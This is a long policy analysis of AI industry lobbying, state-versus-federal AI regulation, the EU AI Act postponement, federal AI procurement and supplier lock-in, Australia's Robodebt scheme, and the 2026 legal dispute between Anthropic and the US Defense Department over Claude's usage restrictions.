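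The president then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. But the Commerce Department first had to identify those laws, and by May 2026 its evaluation had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. An executive order can't repeal a state law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement that treated laws like Colorado's as preempted wherever they conflict with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to do so.

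In March 2026 the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, this time with a more modest plan. The plan would still let states protect children, punish fraud and decide where data centres go. It would stop them from regulating AI development or penalising a developer for someone else's unlawful use of its product, according to the Los Angeles Times article *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Republicans hoped to pass preemption together with popular bills on children's online safety, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

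By June, supporters of preemption were offering federal safety requirements in return. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whom Leading the Future supported in his primary, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that would have frozen state rules on AI development for three years. It would also have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and admit independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes the terms.

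The two legislators introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and it would stop states from imposing new duties on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After the election, Trahan announced a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum and preserve any state law that protects people better. Obernolte has not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

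After 17 months and at least five attempts in Congress, the industry and the White House still had no federal law preempting state AI rules. At a debate on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective" and asked for a consistent national standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Under Trahan's rewrite, companies could face new federal duties and still have to follow stricter laws in some states.

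The industry also fought state AI laws, with mixed results. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a milder one based on giving people notice before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removes important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal delay also suits companies that want few rules, since the audits in the June draft did not become law either.

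### The postponement in the European Union

The European Union had already passed its AI Act, which places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but that summer the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying in Europe, 55% more than in 2021, according to Al Bayan. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held in 2023 were with the industry. Their interviewees also described attempts to weaken the AI Act while legislators were writing it. Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for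 a provision that would have exempted the company.

In an open letter of July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, also asked for a two-year pause. Many of these companies mainly buy AI or build it into other products, rather than sell it. The bodies responsible for the technical standards for compliance were also running late, and the Commission gave this as a reason when it proposed the delay in November 2025.

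American pressure may be another cause, but its effect is hard to isolate. The EU dropped proposed rules on liability for AI harms in February 2025, days after the US vice-president, JD Vance, warned against "onerous" regulation. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the EU's digital policy chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the aim was to cut red tape and denied that the EU was bowing to Vance. Her denial is weak evidence, since an official would probably say the same if the EU had yielded.

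The postponement is therefore weaker evidence of regulatory capture than it first appears. AI companies wanted the delay, but so did their customers, and the missing standards would have been a reason for it even if nobody had lobbied. The evidence would be stronger if the duties still did not apply in 2028 even though the standards were finished.

### What research on lobbying shows

Most of these cases show that companies spent money and that something happened afterwards, but not that the spending caused it. Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and their findings are less dramatic than either lobbyists or their critics suggest. *Delegation and Lobbying* (Groll and O'Halloran, 2025) reviews research in which interest groups supply information to policymakers who lack expertise and time, while lobbyists act as go-betweens who offer personal connections. It cites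 evidence that lobbying affects the content of agency rules, but also large-scale research on how hard it is to change policy even with intense lobbying. If policy is that hard to change, lobbying favours those who are content with existing law, which in Washington includes most of the AI industry because there are few federal rules on AI.

Studies of public comments show that commenters can get an agency's attention without changing its rules. Tran and colleagues describe early research that found no special advantage for businesses, and later research with more data that found they had disproportionate influence on final rules. A newer study by Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text had not changed. Agencies often cite well-funded groups to reject their arguments, so that the rule will stand up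 in court.

Spending can also be a misleading measure in the other direction. Groll and O'Halloran present a model in which an agency proposes a rule and the industry then decides how hard to fight it. The agency dislikes having its proposals pushed back. If the limits that Congress has set do not get in the way, the strictness of the final rule is

final strictness = a − b/(2c)

where a is the strictness the agency wants, b is the burden that each unit of lobbying places on the agency, and c is how costly lobbying is for the industry. Zero means no regulation. Suppose that a is 10 and c is 1. If b is 4, the final strictness is 8, and the model's formula for lobbying effort also gives 8. If b rises to 12, both fall to 4. If b reaches 20, the agency gives up on regulation in advance and the industry does not lobby at all.

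The industry is most powerful when it spends nothing, so measuring its influence by its spending would give exactly the wrong answer. The model assumes that the agency can predict how hard the industry will fight, but real agencies can only guess. Still, a regulator that has lost a few long court cases may well start to write milder rules.

Rising spending can be a sign of weakness. POGO notes that the jump in the third quarter of 2026 came as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of regulation. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites also spend more when they have more to lose. The 60% increase is therefore consistent with either growing influence or fear within the industry.

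Better evidence would come from comparing the later votes of legislators with similar views and districts, only some of whom received help from AI groups. That study has yet to be done because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. Among studies of other industries, Lambert's work on banks that lobbied comes closest.

### Companies that ask for regulation

Al Bayan reports that Anthropic has pressed for stricter regulation, while OpenAI has tried to limit US states' power to legislate. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action was probably more than public relations, since it paid for campaigns to elect people who intend to regulate Anthropic.

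Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed accept that such support can be sincere. One said certain companies might be fully "on board" with putting public health and safety first. A company whose staff believe that AI could be catastrophic has a reason to want rules that also bind its competitors, because it would lose ground to them if it alone were careful.

The former congressional staffer was more suspicious, saying that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it pays nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. *Law Proofing the Future* argues more broadly that laws written for one new technology tend to protect the established companies, which help to shape them. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical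 of the industry, large parts of the industry fought hard against a 2024 California bill that would have required some documentation and review for the most advanced models.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that AI companies' safety work, including privacy technologies, measures against bias, evaluations and alignment techniques, also gives them a way to influence the law. A regulator may accept a company's own tests in place of a binding rule. Even if the tests are good, this is a problem for oversight because the company then chooses what to measure and can change it later.

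The theory that big companies use regulation to keep out small ones does not fit the recent bills very well. The June draft applied its main duties only to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act has its own high threshold. One interviewed expert said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. The staffer's theory, that a company wants to impose its own habits on rivals of similar size, is more plausible but much harder to test. Anthropic's support for strict rules would be better evidence of sincerity if it continued after a rule turned out to cost Anthropic more than it cost OpenAI.

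The disagreement matters more for the feedback loop than the motive. Industry money now funds both sides of the argument about safety rules, which should weaken the industry's overall influence on those rules. But the Bloomberg report describes both election networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". They disagree about how strictly the government should regulate the technology, and neither has an interest in persuading public offices to buy less of it.

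## AI in civilian government offices

Since August 2025, US federal agencies have been able to buy leading AI products for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranges the deals through a programme called OneGov. GSA (2025) started with ChatGPT at $1 per agency and added Claude, Gemini and Grok within two months. Two of the four suppliers have since moved to discounted usage charges, according to the price list in GSA's *Buy SI* (the letters stand for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI):

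| Product | Opening price in 2025 | Terms in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges until December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

GSA wanted to let agencies try AI tools before committing to a long purchasing process, according to Laura Stanton, its acting head of federal acquisition. By September 2026, GSA counted about 3.5 million federal employees with access to AI tools through its OneGov deals. Far fewer may use them, as FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that OpenAI claimed just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

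### What happened at renewal

A month before the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were due to end, neither GSA nor the companies had announced what would replace them. OpenAI then agreed to a 27-month deal starting on 1 October 2026. Anthropic first extended its old offer by a month (Robles, 2026, *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*). Google has extended its offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

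The new OpenAI and Anthropic deals charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Agencies pay no minimum and can stop at any time, so the contracts do little to lock them in. But agencies that once knew their annual bill exactly now have to estimate it. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites a warning from the analyst firm Gartner that suppliers don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. Another firm, Forrester, warns that a few heavy users can run up much of the cost. A percentage discount also doesn't protect agencies from increases in the full price.

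GSA says OneGov's AI deals had saved about $1.4 billion by September, or $400 for each employee with access. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reported that GSA claimed $1.6 billion a month later. If these figures are the difference between promotional and normal prices, they include savings on software that many agencies would never have bought at full price.

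The government's own inventory of AI uses also grew quickly, from 1,757 in 2024 to 3,611 at 56 agencies in 2025, a 105% increase, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Only 1,818 of the 3,611 had reached a pilot or deployment, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* puts the growth at 69%, which fits the higher 2024 total of 2,133 in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies*. Agencies report their own uses and disagree about what counts as one, so the upward trend is more reliable than either percentage.

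### Chat assistants and agents

The OneGov deals have mostly given offices chat assistants, so officials still decide what to do with each summary or draft letter. These offices have delegated much less to AI than the hypothetical benefits agency did.

Agents are arriving more slowly. In August 2025, GSA advertised "agentic solutions" as part of Google's offer, but Google's agent product for government was still in preview 15 months later, according to Will. GSA has also negotiated discounts on software from CORAS. The company's product, Gary, does analysis, reporting and paperwork under rules that people write, with "a person approving every result", according to GSA's announcement. That approval could be a real check if each person approves ten results a day, but probably not if they approve 200.

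The federal experience is good evidence of how fast offices adopt AI, but so far it provides little evidence of what happens when agents prepare most of an office's decisions.

### How an office becomes dependent

Low introductory pricing is the easiest step to document. The Open Contracting Partnership (2025), a group that works on public purchasing, points out that some offices get AI without buying it, through free pilots, grants or new features in software they already own. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, notes that federal purchasing rules already include a warning about suppliers that charge less than cost to win business and recover the money later. ProPublica compares the AI offers to a free security upgrade that Microsoft once gave government customers. In an earlier investigation, it reported that, according to former Microsoft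 employees, the company expected agencies to stay and pay once the free period ended.

People then rebuild their procedures around the product. A permit office might keep its templates, standard instructions and past cases inside one company's chat assistant, and train new staff to work that way. Tillipman calls the result behavioural lock-in and says it has already happened. She told a webinar that she would weep if she had to destroy her own Claude account, with all its projects. The anecdote is rather telling because she is a lawyer who knows the danger well, but a proper test would measure how long an office needs to do the same work with a rival's product.

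Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, said in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left the government that year and 68,000 had joined. The departures followed from the administration's decision to shrink the workforce, not from AI. But the federal chief information officer told Nextgov that the administration hoped AI could make up for some of the lost staff. If it does, offices that rely on it will have fewer people who could take the work back. The remaining staff may also lose their skills. Researchers have measured such losses in experiments elsewhere, but in government offices this is still a prediction.

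Another prediction is that agencies will find their data stuck in a supplier's format. Documents are easy to export, but a supplier may not provide a useful way to export the instructions, links and settings that adapted its assistant to the office.

Finally, someone has to judge whether a replacement is any good. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes many public agencies that buy AI without the expertise to check suppliers' claims or prices. This lack of expertise makes dependence more likely, but it isn't evidence that using AI reduced the agencies' expertise, because they already lacked it when they bought the product.

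### The Claude contract at the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave its workforce Claude in December 2025, after the $1 offer. In October 2026, with that offer about to end, HHS announced it would award Anthropic a contract without competition. HHS argued in its notice that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Several companies sell products that do all of these. Tillipman said the notice looked like an admission of dependence, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition*.

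HHS replied that this was a six-month "bridge" to keep a vital service running until it could hold a competition. Tillipman thought the explanation made matters worse, because the department had known for a year that the cheap offer would end.

However, HHS had already managed without Claude. In February 2026, after a dispute between Anthropic and the military, President Trump told all agencies to stop using the company's products, and HHS switched Claude off. David Timm, a lawyer who handles contract disputes, says in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* that the department was able to "muddle through", presumably with other models. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its chatbot Elsa from Claude to Gemini. A court suspended the president's order in March, and HHS went back to Claude.

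An office that returns to a product may depend on it or simply like it. The Energy Department's top technology official says that "everybody wants" Claude, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*. HHS could leave at short notice, so it was less locked in than the invented benefits agency, which would have needed two years. But HHS did give up competition to avoid the trouble of switching, and competition helps keep a supplier in check.

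If HHS used the right legal procedure, the contract is worth less than $350,000, which is under a twentieth of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in a single quarter. Public contracts this small can't fund the industry's political influence, but usage charges could if agents come to do much of the government's work. HHS has promised to choose several suppliers by competition before the six months are up. Another extension without competition would be stronger evidence of dependence than the first.

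### The federal safeguards

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) anticipated some of these problems in two memoranda issued in April 2025, one on how agencies use AI and one on how they buy it.

M-25-22, the memorandum on buying AI, tells agencies to avoid supplier lock-in and to favour systems that work with other companies' products. It also asks them to track how well AI performs and manage its risks, according to the OECD's summary, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government (OMB Memorandum M-25-22)* (2026). Agencies can avoid lock-in by securing the right to take their data with them and by having the old supplier help a new one take over. They have to ask for these terms before they depend on the product, since the supplier has little reason to grant them afterwards.

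Its companion, M-25-21, deals with "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* lists seven minimum practices:

- testing before use;
- an assessment of the system's likely effects;
- continued monitoring;
- training for the people who operate it;
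- human oversight, with the ability to intervene;
- a way for affected people to appeal;
- consultation with users and the public.

Agencies had until April 2026 to put these into practice, and must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply, according to National Law Review. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. Small, temporary pilots can also be exempt, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. Agencies must publish their waivers with reasons, so outsiders can at least see which requirements each agency has waived.

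There is much less evidence about compliance than about adoption. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in December 2023 that 15 of the 20 agencies reporting AI uses had given incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose ninefold in a year, from 32 to 282. The report came out eight months before OMB's deadline, so it can't show whether agencies met the deadline. Agencies' AI inventories are a poor substitute for an audit. Brookings notes that some uses have no fixed identifier, which makes it hard to track a system from year to year.

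Purchasing law also weakens the protection against lock-in. Federal agencies must buy ordinary commercial products where they can, and the rules for these purchases limit their ability to demand terms that other customers don't get (Yale Journal on Regulation). In 2026, GSA proposed a standard contract clause that covers control of data and the ability to move it. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agrees that the clause addresses real gaps, including weak exit rights, but objects to its political conditions on what AI may output and where it may come from.

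The two memoranda don't bind state governments, which run many of the services that affect people most. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. Some of these contracts last ten years or more.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits, is the best-known case of a government automating decisions and losing control of the results. It used simple arithmetic, not modern AI.

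Benefits in Australia depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office held only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided a person's annual income by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly earnings they had reported. A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software would count A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those when she was unemployed, and calculate a debt that she did not owe.

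Before Robodebt, an official looked at a mismatch like this and could ask the employer for pay records. The scheme, which began with a pilot in 2015, removed that check and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Under the scheme, the department started up to 20,000 cases a week, when it had previously been able to handle about 20,000 a year.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the 2021 Federal Court judgment that approved a settlement. It collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them.

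People inside and outside the department noticed the error early. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who knew how to check a case by hand, complained to the head of the department in 2017. The same year, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that debts based on averaging had no legal basis, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It did not concede until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued for debts. In 2020 it promised refunds.

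A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in 2023 on how this had happened. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and established who had known what. The courts had already stopped the scheme by then.

In Robodebt, balancing feedback worked but took more than four years. The case offers no evidence about most of the loop, because no AI company profited from it and the department did not depend on a supplier. It does show that skilled staff are not enough to stop an error, since Taylor saw the mistake and her managers ignored her. Outsiders could still work out what the software was doing because the rule was so simple. If an AI system had weighed hundreds of details in each file, Carney and Amato's lawyers might have found its errors much harder to demonstrate.

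### Green's objection to human review

Restoring human review, the obvious remedy for Robodebt, may not provide the intended protection. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms and compares what they require of reviewers with research on what reviewers can do. People often defer to an algorithm, and when they overrule one, they often reject good advice.

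The promise can then cause harm itself. An agency that would never let a faulty system decide alone can adopt it by adding a reviewer. If the system goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame instead of the managers who chose it and the company that sold it. *AI and Human Oversight* cites work that calls the reviewer's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

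Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that tests support any human review it plans. The public would then examine this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. At the invented benefits agency, managers would have had to plant errors in the drafts and count how many the approvers caught at 200 drafts a day. If the approvers caught one error in ten, the agency could not have counted them as a safeguard.

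M-25-21 requires testing and an assessment before use, but the agency judges its own work and can grant its own waivers. The outside approval Green proposes would be slower and might also delay harmless systems. *AI and Human Oversight* suggests matching the form of oversight to the risk, so that people decide each case where mistakes would be serious and only monitor the system elsewhere. This takes fewer resources, but it assigns the hardest cases to human reviewers without first establishing that they can do the job, which was Green's complaint.

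Dishonesty can undermine either approach. The royal commission found that the Robodebt proposal put to ministers left out the lawyers' view that the law would have to change. Public review would at least have given people with irregular work a chance to point out that incomes can vary from one fortnight to the next.

### When AI helps a government supervise

AI could also make public offices easier to check. Robodebt averaged people's income partly because collecting and reading payslips took too much staff time. Software that read payslips accurately could have calculated each person's actual earnings for each fortnight, leaving officials time for the cases where the records disagreed.

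American agencies were using AI this way before the OneGov deals. *Government by Algorithm*, a 2020 study by David Engstrom, Daniel Ho and colleagues, describes software at the Social Security Administration that checks draft disability decisions for possible errors, such as contradictory findings. A person writes the decision and the software reviews it, the reverse of the arrangement Green criticises. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, used machine learning to pick out possible insider trading from far more data than its investigators could read. A regulator with too few engineers might use AI to work through the technical material that AI companies send it.

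Scott Veitch's *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that states cannot stay in charge this way, because the more deeply a state builds AI into its work, the less able it becomes to govern the technology, however strict its laws. The argument is legal and philosophical, and the Social Security software is a counterexample to its strongest form.

But agency staff built more than half of the systems in the 2020 study themselves, so they knew how the software worked and could change it. An office that rents a general-purpose assistant by the token starts without that knowledge. GSA sells agencies a service called USAi for testing and comparing models from different companies, which could help them judge a replacement if they keep enough people who can recognize a good answer.

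## The dispute between Anthropic and the US military

In July 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts of up to $200 million each with four American AI companies. One of them, Anthropic, then refused to let the military use its model Claude for every lawful purpose, and by March 2026 the department had formally declared the company a risk to its supply chain. The dispute is a useful test of dependence because the department decided to leave, Anthropic would not give way, and both had to explain themselves in court.

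### What the Pentagon had bought

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputed. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government. Anthropic had gone through 18 months of vetting to obtain a Top Secret clearance.

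Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement.

These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, or alter a model or switch it off after delivery. It would have learned of a breach only if someone told it.

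### The ultimatum

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Congress did not vote on the clause, and nobody outside Anthropic had voted on the two prohibitions.

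Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei in person that his concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, treating Claude as a danger to national security. Or he might treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide it without restrictions.

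Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Hegseth's order covered far more than military software, so a company that sewed uniforms could not have used Claude in its payroll office.

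The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. All the reasoning for it was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

One of the two laws that Hegseth used gave Congress a check by requiring him to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. The check failed because he sent six identical letters that discussed no such measures, and Congress did not ask for more information.

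### Who should decide

The government argues that if a use of force is lawful, the officials who answer to the public for it should decide whether to go ahead, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. On this view, an unelected supplier that adds its own limits is making rules for the armed forces. If every supplier set different limits, the military's options in a crisis would also depend on whose software it was running.

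The Pentagon also worried about relying on Claude during operations. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time to request an exception. That call may come too late if a missile is already in the air. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, which made him doubt that the software would keep working when soldiers needed it. The government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

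*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the most careful version of this case. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then cannot be certain what their tools will do.

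Amodei conceded that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he argued that Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and did not think it could reliably operate lethal weapons without a person involved. On this view, Anthropic was refusing to sell a product for a job the product could not do safely, as an engineer might refuse to certify an unsafe bridge.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law had not kept up. Suppose an agency lawfully holds records on ten million people but has enough staff to read only a few thousand files. The staff shortage protects everyone else, although no law requires this protection. An AI system that reads all ten million files removes it without anyone breaking a rule. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of protection implicit control. A supplier's refusal to allow such use can substitute for it until a legislature acts.

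In February, the Pentagon's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If that was true, Anthropic's limits on these two uses would have barely restricted the military at the time, and the two sides were mainly fighting over who would decide in future cases.

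The democratic argument is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do, but it does not justify cutting Anthropic off from a company that makes military uniforms. Anthropic's argument is a strong reason for it to refuse to sell. The public still cannot depend on company policy as a safeguard, because Anthropic had already dropped most of its restrictions in the negotiations and was just as free to drop the other two.

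### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 2010 law on defence purchases | 2018 law on supply chain security |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Main legal question | Might an "adversary" sabotage the system? | Might "any person" manipulate the product? |
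| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Designation in November 2026 | Set aside | In force |

The California judge, Rita Lin, had already blocked the president's order and the first designation in March. In August she found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all business with Anthropic. They had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, since the evidence showed that it couldn't. Their remaining argument was that the government did not trust Anthropic, but Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms.

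The appeals court in Washington read the 2018 law differently, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes in detail. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions "trapped in amber". It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company favoured regulation.

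The remark about amber describes a dependence that exists even without a kill switch. A military that owns a working copy of a model still needs the supplier if next year's model will be much better.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must also accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

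Neither court ruled on whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The judges could decide only whether Hegseth had used his powers lawfully. At the hearing in Washington in May, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess his judgement of the risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

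On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request, warning that companies cannot promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed the request (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The case was still open that month. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case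 because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How much the military depended on Claude

*US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's reported military uses.

Accounts of Claude's use in particular operations are less certain. In his court papers, Michael confirmed that a contractor used Claude in a sensitive operation abroad but did not name it. Press reports identified the operation as the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and said that Anthropic had raised concerns about it with Palantir, a defence software company. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he did not object to that use of Claude.

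CNBC also reported that Claude supported American operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in that conflict and says humans make the final decisions. That does not confirm that the tools included Claude, or show how closely anyone checked the tools' output.

The length of the transition is a better measure of lock-in. The Treasury removed Claude within about a week of the president's order. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days, ending on 1 September. That is about a quarter of the time the hypothetical benefits agency would have needed, so by that standard the military was only moderately locked in.

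It is unclear how completely the Pentagon has stopped using Claude. The appeals court said in April that the Pentagon had terminated its contracts with Anthropic and begun removing Claude, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But in the California case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. When an interviewer asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities" or supply chain work, which does not rule out other uses.

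The published court findings do not include an estimate of what replacing Claude would cost. Trade associations of government contractors told the California court that their members had lost contracts, frozen partnerships and faced re-engineering products that contained Claude. These groups wanted the court to stop the ban, so they had reason to stress the disruption. Still, their account suggests that contractors bore much of the cost, and that some had not known how widely Claude was used in their own work.

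The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with it within hours of the ban. By 1 May, xAI, Google and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems. The Pentagon had dealt with four AI companies since 2025, which probably did more to prevent lock-in than any clause in Anthropic's contract.

The terms that competitors accepted are harder to establish. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all of these contracts, but OpenAI had reportedly agreed a "safety layer" with the Pentagon. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information, a technology news site, claimed to have obtained. He was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the customer to OpenAI. Without the signed contracts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI negotiated a real limit or accepted everything that Anthropic had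 refused.

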